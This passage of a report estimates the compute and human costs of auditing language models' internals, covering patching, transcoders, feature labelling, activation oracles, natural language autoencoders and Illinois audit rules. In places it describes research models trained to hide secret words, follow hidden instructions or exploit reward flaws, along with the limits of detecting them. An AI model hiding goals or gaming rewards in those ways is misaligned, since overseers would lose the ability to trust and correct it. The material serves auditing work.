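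The components are usually feed-forward parts and attention heads. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head selects separately which earlier tokens to take information from. Assuming 128 heads in each of its 100 layers, the large model has 12,800 heads and 100 feed-forward parts, or 12,900 components, each of which needs its own run. A run over 1,000 tokens takes 6.4×10^14 operations, so running all of them takes about 5.8 GPU-hours and costs $17. Reusing the results already computed for the layers before the patched one can roughly halve both the time and the cost.

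The sweep treats each component as a single unit over the whole prompt, but an auditor may want to know at which token a head affected the answer, or which neurons in a feed-forward part did. The auditor may also need to test components in pairs, because when two do the same job, replacing either one alone changes little. The table gives the calculated compute for one 1,000-token prompt on the large model.

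| What the auditor tests | Runs | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each component | 12,900 | 5.8 | $17 |
| Each component at each token | 12.9 million | 5,770 | $17,000 |
| Each pair of components | 83 million | 37,200 | $110,000 |
| Each neuron at each token | 6.6 billion | 2.9 million | $8.7 million |

The last row comes to about 4% of the compute assumed for training the model. The same problem arises with real models such as Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token for Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. They also note that researchers usually average over many pairs of prompts, which multiplies every figure by the number of pairs.

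### Estimating all the effects at once

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate based on gradients. The auditor runs the model once on each prompt, then makes one backward pass from the output of the first run. For every component,

effect ≈ (value in second run − value in first run) × gradient.

The two forward runs and the backward pass take about 6 operations per parameter per token. For the large model and 1,000 tokens, that is five seconds of one H100's time, or less than half a cent. The same passes give estimates for every head and neuron at every token. Keeping the model on its two servers while the analyst reads the results will cost more than the passes themselves.

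Kramár and colleagues rank the components by estimated effect, then test them exactly with activation patching, starting from the top of the list. On the large model, testing the top 1,000 would take 27 GPU-minutes and cost $1.32. These tests remove false positives, but a component whose effect is wrongly estimated as near zero may rank too low to be tested.

They found two common causes of such misses. The first is saturated attention, where a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. A small change barely affects the head, so the gradient is close to zero, even though fully replacing the activation could redirect its attention completely. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the later steps, which takes less compute than two more forward passes.

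The second is cancellation, where a component pushes the answer one way directly and the other way through later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in one can make the estimated total far too small. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the results. The large model would need 100 backward passes, or about 13 cents of compute. Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of low-ranked components together to put a statistical limit on the size of any effect they missed.

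Researchers also apply the approximation to connections between components. The large model has tens of millions of these connections. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced edge attribution patching, which scores every connection from the same few passes and keeps the top k as the circuit, the part of the model that carries out the task. The method fails when the chosen measure of change has a zero gradient. One popular measure, the divergence between the original and altered output probabilities, has this problem because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed. A later version, described in the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), integrates gradients to make the circuits more faithful to the model, but takes more passes.

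In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked for the main source of the remaining error. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the component's value, but they found that most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network, not the patched component. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Using the component's curvature to correct the estimate produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

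Their own correction adds the network's second-order response to the estimate:

effect ≈ gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the component's value and H is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. Applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Integrated gradients, the usual alternative, would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models of that size, or $1,770 at the H100 price used here.

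Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the components whose estimates look unreliable. But each component needs its own correction, which takes at least as many operations as patching it exactly, so an auditor with a short list of doubtful components may as well patch them.

### How many tests does a reliable claim need?

A result from one pair of prompts may not hold for the next. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how many interventions it takes to certify a claim about a model's internals at a chosen error rate. They proved that the average number must be at least

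log(1/α) ÷ D

where α is the accepted probability of certifying a false claim. D is the information each intervention gives for telling the real mechanism apart from the nearest one that would make the claim false. For a claim such as "at most three heads are enough for this task", D shrinks with the square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the required rate. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the cost.

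The researchers tested the method on seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, using the Mary-and-John problem, capital-city recall and multiple-choice questions. They first searched for small candidate sets of attention heads, then registered each claim along with the compute they predicted it would need. For each test, they drew a new pair of prompts and ran the model on one, replacing the chosen heads' outputs with those from the other. The test succeeded if the model switched to the other prompt's answer.

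He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims at a 5% error rate, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions per claim. The number of interventions fell within the range registered beforehand for 89% of the claims, so an auditor could estimate the compute needed before starting. The usual practice of measuring a circuit's success on a batch of prompts was much less reliable. With 100 prompts, claims that were false by half a percentage point passed 38% of the time, and with 2,000 prompts they still passed 16% of the time.

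Showing that no smaller circuit would be enough is more expensive, because the auditor has to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000, or roughly 1.8 per pair. The large reference model has 82 million pairs of heads. At the same rate, with two 100-token runs per intervention, ruling them all out would take about 13,000 GPU-hours and cost $39,000.

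Earlier research had suggested that a model's refusals of harmful requests depend on a single direction in its activations. He and colleagues used the same method to certify this in five models, with 120 to 200 interventions each. Removing the direction cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%.

These certificates apply only to the kind of prompts the researchers sampled. An auditor looking for a hidden goal would need many prompts on which the goal affects the answer, and matching prompts on which it doesn't. Finding those prompts could be harder than running the tests.

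### Are larger models harder to trace?

A sweep takes more compute on a larger model because there are more heads and each run takes more compute. Researchers have often assumed that circuits are also more spread out and harder to isolate in larger models.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, every attention head has its own keys and values, the numbers it uses to select tokens and read from them. In Qwen2.5, groups of heads share keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove, in order of importance, to reduce performance on a task by 80%.

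| Model | Naming the recipient | Continuing a repeated sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the families is much larger than any trend with size. Venkatesh argues that frontier models may be easier to trace than people expect, since most of them use grouped-query attention or something similar.

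This comparison cannot isolate the effect of sharing keys and values because, as Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families also differ in training data and training method. Isolating it would require models that differ only in whether they share keys and values. The removals are also hard to compare, because removing one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it.

In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts is in the first layer, where damage might disrupt almost any task. Venkatesh's control removes a random head from a middle layer, so it doesn't rule this out.

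He and colleagues also found no simple relation between a model's size and the size of its circuits. Three models from one family recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The 0.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter models each needed three attention heads for this, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two. Neither study tested a model larger than 8 billion parameters. If circuits in frontier models are just as compact, an auditor will have fewer components to confirm and interpret, but will still need a full sweep or an approximation to find them.

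### From heads to features

Patching might show that a certain head in layer 40 matters without showing what it contributed. Researchers at Anthropic developed the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to trace an answer through recognisable concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the CLT in detail.

When a model strengthens the same concept over several layers, each layer's single-layer transcoder has to learn that concept again. On a prompt about which country Copenhagen is in, single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced the chain to features in the first layer.

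Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads from one layer but can write to that layer and every later one. For each token, the CLT finds the few active features at each layer, as a single-layer transcoder does. It then multiplies each feature's activation by a separate output direction for every layer the feature writes to. To rebuild a layer's feed-forward output, it adds up the contributions from the features at that layer and all earlier ones.

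These separate directions make CLTs large. Let the model have L layers and width d, and let the CLT have m features per layer. The encoders hold L × m × d weights. In the decoders, features in the first layer write to L layers, those in the second to L − 1, and so on down to one. The decoders therefore hold

(L + (L − 1) + … + 1) × m × d = L(L + 1)/2 × m × d

weights, so their size grows with the square of the depth. For the medium reference model, with 62 layers, a CLT has 16 times as many weights as a set of single-layer transcoders with the same features. With dense training, the $17,200 set with 262,144 features per layer would become a CLT costing about $280,000.

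That comparison is somewhat unfair to CLTs, because they need fewer features in total to explain as much. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs did as well as single-layer transcoders on some measures and better on others.

Sparse kernels, programs that skip multiplications by zero, save more compute with a CLT than with single-layer dictionaries because so many of a CLT's weights are in its decoders. Most of the remaining compute is in the encoders, whose size grows in proportion to the number of layers, L. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that sparse kernels could reduce the number of operations by a factor of up to L/2, though they hadn't implemented them. McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels for *Gemma Scope 2* and report that compute then grew roughly in proportion to L.

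The weights still have to fit in memory. A CLT for the medium model with 262,144 features per layer would have 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they would fill the memory of 71 H100s, not counting the other data that training keeps in memory.

This probably explains why *Gemma Scope 2* includes CLTs only for the 270-million- and 1-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. McDougall and colleagues don't explicitly say why they stopped there, but they describe splitting the decoder across many devices and say that multi-layer dictionaries need much more computing power to train than single-layer ones, even with their improvements. For all five models, they also released a dictionary that needs less computing power, with features that span four selected layers.

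To save training time, each multi-layer dictionary was started from features already learned by single-layer ones. Combining all of those features produced many duplicates, so they were selected layer by layer, starting with the earliest, and any later feature that closely matched one already chosen was skipped.

### What CLT training has cost

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports measured training times for two small models on a server with eight H100s. Ameisen and colleagues gave only estimates, for two versions of Gemma 2, and assumed the chips would reach 50% of their peak speed.

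| Model | Total features | Training tokens | H100-hours | Cost at $2.95 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3 million | 209 million | 41 | $120 | Measured |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 million | 307 million | 141 | $415 | Measured |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 | $620 | Estimated |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 | $11,300 | Estimated |

The estimate is 18 times as high for the larger Gemma model as for the smaller one. The larger model has 2.5 times as many features and three times as many tokens, and each feature writes to more layers and has longer output directions.

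The measured and estimated rows aren't directly comparable. By the usual rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, dense training of the Llama CLT should take about 26 GPU-hours at this report's assumed chip speed, less than a fifth of the measured time. The measured time for GPT-2 is 27 times the estimate, partly because Draye and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, which H100s process more slowly. If training a CLT for Gemma 2 9B fell as far short of the assumed speed as the Llama run did, it would cost more than $50,000. The measured times also exclude the runs used to find the best settings.

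Even with these budgets, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only partly imitate the original model. The Llama CLT accounted for about 75% of the variation in the feed-forward outputs. Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens, but its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

### Building an attribution graph

Once a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) exists, an auditor can use it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software for drawing these graphs. In one example, they ask Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

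The program first runs the model and records which features are active. It then freezes the attention patterns and the scaling factors that keep the model's numbers in range. With these fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. The program also adds error nodes for whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct, so that the total matches the real model's output exactly.

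Next, the program makes a backward pass from each output token and each active feature to measure how much everything earlier influenced that target. The result has far too many connections to read, so the program removes the weaker ones. With Anthropic's default settings, this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections. The analyst then groups similar features by hand. In the Dallas example, the groups run from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

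The graph describes the imitation, so the analyst still has to test the graph on the model itself. In one such test, Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and strengthened the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, which changed the model's top answer from Austin to Sacramento.

The marginal cost grows with the square of the prompt's length, because a longer prompt has more active features, which require more backward passes, and each pass covers more tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku's CLT had an average of 235 active features per token. At that rate, a full graph for a 1,000-token prompt on the large reference model would need 235,000 backward passes, which would take 105 GPU-hours and cost $310. A 50-token prompt would cost under a dollar. These times and costs are upper limits because freezing parts of the model lets the program skip some of each pass.

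The auditor can also limit the graph to the most influential features. Tracing the longer prompt with 10,000 features would cost at most $13. A limit may be necessary anyway, because the full table of connections would have 55 billion entries.

Each graph explains the choice of one token, so an auditor would need 500 graphs to explain every token of a 500-token answer. It makes more sense to trace only the few tokens that determine what the model does, such as whether it agrees to a request. If the outcome is determined gradually over the answer, there may be no single token to pick.

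### What the graphs leave out

The method freezes attention, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active after "(B)", but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. They report many cases in which this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless".

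Error nodes can also hide why a model gave its answer. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling, almost every node for the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. A safety auditor might want to examine disguised requests like this one, but they are unlike most of the text CLTs are trained on.

A more general test is to replace all the feed-forward layers with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and leave out the error nodes. In this test on a small research model, Anthropic's best CLT predicted the same next token as the original model on half of the prompts. The test used only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but without high confidence. When the researchers altered a feature, the graph's predictions of the effects were reasonably good one layer later but became much worse over many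 layers.

A CLT can also skip real steps. In the Copenhagen example, single-layer transcoders suggested that Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which the two reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT's graph omits this process, so its shorter explanation is wrong if the model really works that way.

The training objective encourages such shortcuts. It penalises active features, but the penalty increases little when a feature that is already active also writes to another layer. Suppose a model computes B from A in an early layer, then C from B in a later one. A CLT could rebuild both B and C directly from A, and its graph would show a single step from A to C. This is a serious weakness for an auditor who wants to know whether the model worked out an answer or recalled it. Comparing the graph with one from single-layer transcoders may reveal the missing step, though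 those transcoders can also be unfaithful.

### Using fewer dictionaries

Auditors can avoid the fixed amount of compute that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) requires by building graphs from single-layer transcoders or plain neurons. Ameisen and colleagues expect that even neurons would yield plenty of useful findings, although neurons did substantially worse in their tests than either kind of transcoder.

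*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* places only four SAEs in the model, about ten layers apart, on the numbers passed from one layer to the next. Everything later layers can use passes through those points. The method then learns which features to keep, looking for the smallest set that preserves the model's preference for the right answer. Because it evaluates features together, it can keep those that matter only in combination. For the medium reference model, training six SAEs with 262,144 features would cost about $1,660, compared with $17,200 for one in every layer.

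One of the resulting circuits recovered 95% of the model's performance with fewer than 20 features. The researchers also studied how Gemma predicts the result of looking up a name in a Python dictionary, which maps keys to values. If the name isn't a key, Python reports an error. The circuit relied heavily on features that detect repeated words, which suggested that the model might be checking only whether the name had appeared before. The researchers tested this with a dictionary that listed the name as a value instead of a key. The model gave 66% probability to a number and only 8% to the error message, which was the correct output.

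The method shows which information the answer depends on, but not where or how the model computed it. A fact worked out in an early layer and used only at the end appears in every SAE in between. On tasks like the Mary-and-John problem, each name needs its own feature in all four SAEs, so the circuits become large even though the middle layers may only pass the names along.

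## What does it cost to turn internal measurements into findings?

An auditor can use a trained dictionary to see that, say, feature 9,004 in layer 0 was active on a certain token. Before that counts as evidence, the auditor has to work out what the feature responds to, test that description, and decide which of several million features matter to the question. On the medium reference model, labelling a feature and testing the label carefully can cost about 12 times as much as training it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the longest stage of working with a dictionary and the one where the process becomes less reliable.

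### How a language model labels a feature

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Later researchers adapted the approach to dictionary features. The pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) is typical.

They first ran the model and its dictionary over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. One run covers every feature and would cost about $13 on the large reference model. For each feature, they then picked 40 passages of 32 tokens each, marked the tokens that activated it, and asked Llama 3.1 70B to describe the pattern in a sentence or so.

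They scored the label by giving it to a language model along with new passages, some of which activated the feature. In a detection test, the model predicts which passages activate the feature. In a fuzzing test, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the feature activates on those tokens. Bills and colleagues had used a more demanding test, simulation, in which GPT-4 predicts how strongly the feature activates at every token.

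A feature's label depends on which passages are used to produce it. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A label mentioning only "stop" would be too broad, and one mentioning only "don't stop" would be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the passages with the strongest activations were narrow, while labels based on passages from the whole range of activations were sometimes vague.

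In a dictionary with 131,000 features per layer for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features were never active in the 10-million-token sample. With text closer to the dictionary's training data, that fell to 1%. An auditor interested in rare behaviour may therefore need a larger sample, or one chosen to include it.

### How far to trust a label

The vast majority of the first labels scored badly, according to OpenAI's summary of the 2023 work. Only a little over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that even the most confident of these labels had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts named.

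Labels for dictionary features do better. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the median label scored about 75% on detection and fuzzing. When a feature was predicted to be active based on its label, the prediction was right 85% of the time on average, but these predictions caught only 64% of the cases where the feature was active. The second number matters more to an auditor, who sees an active feature and wants to know whether its label applies, because about a third of the time it wouldn't.

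The scores are imperfect too. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 labels and found that their ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.59 with detection scores, and only 0.32 with scores from the test that uses the least compute, which compares numerical summaries of the label and the passage. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices in the labelling pipeline account for most of the variation in scores, so scores from different pipelines may not be comparable.

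Some features are also hard to explain from the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that made Gemma produce words about reputation, although its activating passages had no simple pattern. For such features, a label based on the feature's effect on the output works better and may take less compute. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) estimates that its alternative methods use a hundredth to a thousandth of the compute needed to search for activating text.

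### What labels cost

EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with earlier methods would cost about $200,000, or 13 cents per feature. With its own pipeline, the same job would cost $1,300 using Llama 3.1, or less than a tenth of a cent per feature. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet would raise the total to $8,500. Much of the saving came from dropping simulation scoring, which cost 38 times as much as detection or fuzzing on the same language model.

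Those prices assumed a test on only five passages. Paulo and colleagues estimated that testing labels on 100 passages with Llama 70B would cost $5,880 per million features for detection and $6,760 for fuzzing. They estimated only $200 per million for writing the labels. That looks low, since the 40 example passages alone would cost about $440 at the token price implied by their test costs, but by either figure, testing a label properly costs far more than writing it.

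More recently, researchers have spent some of the savings on better tests. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) reports a cost of about 2.35 cents per feature to label and evaluate cross-layer transcoder features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an AI agent that tests and revises its own labels for 0.6 cents per feature, or up to 13 cents with frontier models.

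The table multiplies these per-feature prices to give the cost of labelling a whole dictionary.

| Method | Cost per feature | One million features | One billion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 methods, as estimated by EleutherAI | $0.13 | $133,000 | $133 million |
| EleutherAI, with Llama 3.1 | $0.0009 | $870 | $870,000 |
| Paulo and colleagues, label only | $0.0002 | $200 | $200,000 |
| Paulo and colleagues, label and both 100-passage tests | $0.013 | $12,800 | $12.8 million |
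| Chen and colleagues | $0.0235 | $23,500 | $23.5 million |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, cheapest version | $0.006 | $6,000 | $6 million |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, frontier models | up to $0.13 | up to $130,000 | up to $130 million |

An auditor would get about a billion features by training a dictionary of 16.8 million features, about the size of OpenAI's for GPT-4, on each of the medium model's 62 layers. The training would cost about $1.1 million.

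For open models, someone may already have explained some of the internals. Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for exploring model internals, announced in November that it had 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community.

### Labelling only the features that matter

An auditor with a specific question can find the relevant features first and label only those. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent does this by comparing groups of prompts, such as requests about explosives and similar harmless requests, and testing whether each feature's activations are higher in one group. Testing a million features at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50,000 false alarms, so the agent corrects for the number of tests and discards small differences. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4% of them.

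For each feature it investigates, the agent writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs the model on them, and revises the label to fix its mistakes. One feature was originally labeled as being about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it responded to informal French.

A revised label ranked first for 79% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and for 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates are weaker evidence that revising improves labels than they seem, because the agent made up to four revisions per feature. If the original and four revisions were all equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

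Chen and colleagues label only the features that most affect the answer. They use a version of attribution patching to estimate how much each feature contributed, then keep the top few for each prompt. This cut the cost of labelling one dictionary from about $12,300 to $103. At their price per feature, that means labelling about 4,400 features instead of 520,000.

Even 200 selected features per prompt recovered only 43% of the model's preference for the right name on the Mary-and-John problem in Llama-3.2-1B, and 55% in Gemma 2 2B. The features left out could include the one the auditor needed. Like activation patching, the method also requires pairs of prompts that isolate the behaviour.

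Another way to save money is to skip features that are unlikely to have a clear meaning. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on Boltz-1, a model used in biology. Labelling only the features that recurred across separately trained dictionaries cut the measured cost per interpretable feature from $1.69 to $0.33. The totals imply that this method found about 9 interpretable features instead of 17. The $0.33 figure also excludes the cost of training the extra dictionaries.

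### Asking another model to read the activations

Auditors can also train a language model to describe activations directly, without a dictionary. An activation oracle is a copy of the audited model, trained further to answer questions about activations. The auditor writes a question containing placeholder tokens, such as whether the audited model is trying to hide something, and a program adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own at those positions.

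*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained its oracles on about 65 million tokens of questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and exercises in predicting nearby text. Training took 10 H100-hours, or about $30, for an 8-billion-parameter model. A 70-billion-parameter model took 90 hours on H200s, a newer chip, or $266 at the H100 price. If training time keeps growing in proportion to parameter count, an oracle for the large reference model would cost about $1,200. Each short question after that would cost well under a tenth of a cent at the assumed chip speed.

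The researchers tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Some models gave hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden encoded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. But on one of the three kinds of secret, prompting the model without looking at its activations worked better than the oracle.

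An oracle answers only the questions an auditor thinks to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) removes this limitation with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models, both based on the audited one. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first model when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

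The main stage of training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, which is 576 GPU-hours or about $1,700. It raised how much of the variation in the activations the NLA could reconstruct from 38% to 71%. A dictionary of 262,144 features for one layer of a similar model would cost about $1,000, including collecting the activations, but labelling the features and running both 100-passage tests would add about $3,400. An NLA can therefore be cheaper for a single layer. The same training would cost about $20,000 for the large reference model, scaling by parameter count to its 322 billion parameters.

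An NLA has to be trained on the right layer, though. In a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system, the output of NLAs for a layer just before the midpoint mentioned those flaws. The output of NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only some of the resulting habits. An auditor who doesn't know which layer to use may have to train NLAs for several.

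NLAs also take much more compute to use than a dictionary. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing one token takes roughly 500 times as much compute as processing it. For the large model, describing 50 tokens would cost about three cents at the assumed chip speed, and describing a billion would cost $660,000. Real costs would be higher, because chips generate text less efficiently than they process input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

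### Fluent but false descriptions

An NLA's training objective doesn't require its descriptions to be true, or even readable. They stay readable because the researchers first train the NLA on summaries written by Claude and then penalise it for drifting too far from ordinary language. When the researchers checked descriptions against the original text, they found many false claims, and further training didn't reduce the rate. Given a passage about Korean royal history, for example, the NLA named a historical source the passage didn't mention.

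Claims were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred across several tokens. The researchers recommend reading descriptions for themes and confirming anything important with another method. But these checks only cover claims about the text, so a claim that the model suspects it is being tested can't be checked this way.

Accurate rebuilding doesn't guarantee a good description either, because a description can contain enough clues to identify an activation without explaining what the activation means. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an earlier system by Chalnev whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better.

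Oracles have a similar problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, in which case the auditor learns nothing they couldn't have learned by reading the text. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by around 10%, and that the oracles sometimes invented confident explanations.

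Secret-word models avoid the first problem because the word never appears in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on 12 such models, using NLAs trained on the models before they learned their secret words. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. An auditor who reads many positions would probably see the word several times, but would still have to recognise it as the secret.

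That test also suggests that auditors don't always need to retrain an NLA when a model changes. This matters because, according to the same paper, training a new one for each version would cost more than the audit. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that NLAs could be reused on lightly retrained models. Reconstruction was noticeably worse only for the largest of the four models tested, which is discouraging for auditors of frontier models.

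### Analysts and agents

Human time is expensive compared with most of this computing. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that understanding an attribution graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. At the $20,000 per person-month assumed earlier, an hour of an analyst's time costs about $125. Three hours on a graph would cost $375, while computing the graph for a 50-token prompt costs less than a dollar. Tracing all 500 tokens of an answer, with one graph per token and three hours per graph, would take more than nine person-months.

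Language models already do most feature labelling because human labelling is too slow and expensive at scale. At an assumed five minutes per feature, labelling a million features by hand would take 83,000 hours and cost about $10 million. In EleutherAI's comparison, labels written by language models were similar to those written by a person, although the person labelled only 35 features.

Agents can now carry out whole investigations too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 tools for talking to the reward-exploiting model, reading its activations and searching its training data. The agent formed and tested its own hypotheses, then wrote a report. At assumed prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, a run that reads 5 million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $18, about as much as nine minutes of an analyst's time.

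People still had to decide what counted as success. Two of the researchers graded 22 of the agent's reports by hand and adjusted an automatic grader until it agreed with them. To measure whether a model suspected it was in a test, they also graded 186 NLA descriptions by hand and compared their grades with those of another automatic grader. The two sets of grades agreed 97% of the time. This work is needed for each type of question rather than each run, so it matters less as the auditor runs more investigations.

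The agents' judgement was also uneven. They did better when they could search only the model's pretraining text than when they could search all its training data. In the second case, they assumed that the problem came from later training and spent most of their effort there. An experienced analyst might make the same mistake, but a hundred copies of one agent would probably all make it. This investigation also had a known right answer, which audits of commercial models rarely have.

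### Why model size matters less here

Ignoring fixed costs such as checking a grader, the cost of interpretation is roughly

(features labelled × cost per label) + (questions × cost per investigation).

The cost of a label depends on the length of the prompt and the answer and on the price of the model that writes the label, not directly on the audited model's parameter count. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) estimates that labelling one set of GPT-2 dictionaries would cost $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o, about 17 times as much.

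Model size still affects cost indirectly, since a larger model has more neurons and may need a larger dictionary. The large reference model has 15 times as many parameters as the medium one (322 billion versus 21.5 billion) but only about five times as many neurons. Labeling each sign of each neuron's activation and running both 100-passage tests would cost about $34,000 for the medium model and $168,000 for the large one. Plain-language readers are the main exception because they are copies of the audited model, so the compute needed to train and run them grows roughly in proportion to its parameter count.

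## What do audit rules ask for, and what can auditors spend?

Illinois will be the first US state to make frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year, beginning in 2028. Those auditors will check whether a company obeys the law and has working controls, which they can probably do largely from documents and interviews. Outsiders who study a frontier model's internals in 2026 do so with its developer's permission. Few of them publish what their work costs, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported spending about $400,000 on API credits in one six-day investigation. It estimated that a rigorous two-month version would cost over $10 million.

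### State laws in the US

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which build frontier models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

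Each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act and assesses the internal controls meant to keep it compliant. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards.

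The Act mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and update it every year. According to the official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework has to cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the developer's own use of its models. Developers also have to publish a report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model.

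An audit therefore involves a model's internals mainly when the developer has promised work on them. If a framework commits the company to running deception probes on every new model, the auditor has to check whether it did and may want to rerun them. An auditor could probably complete the audit without recording any activations if the framework doesn't mention interpretability, so a developer worried about audits might prefer to promise less.

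The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns about this arrangement. It recommends standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and new payment models to make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. In Illinois, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will enforce the Act, and private citizens can't sue under it.

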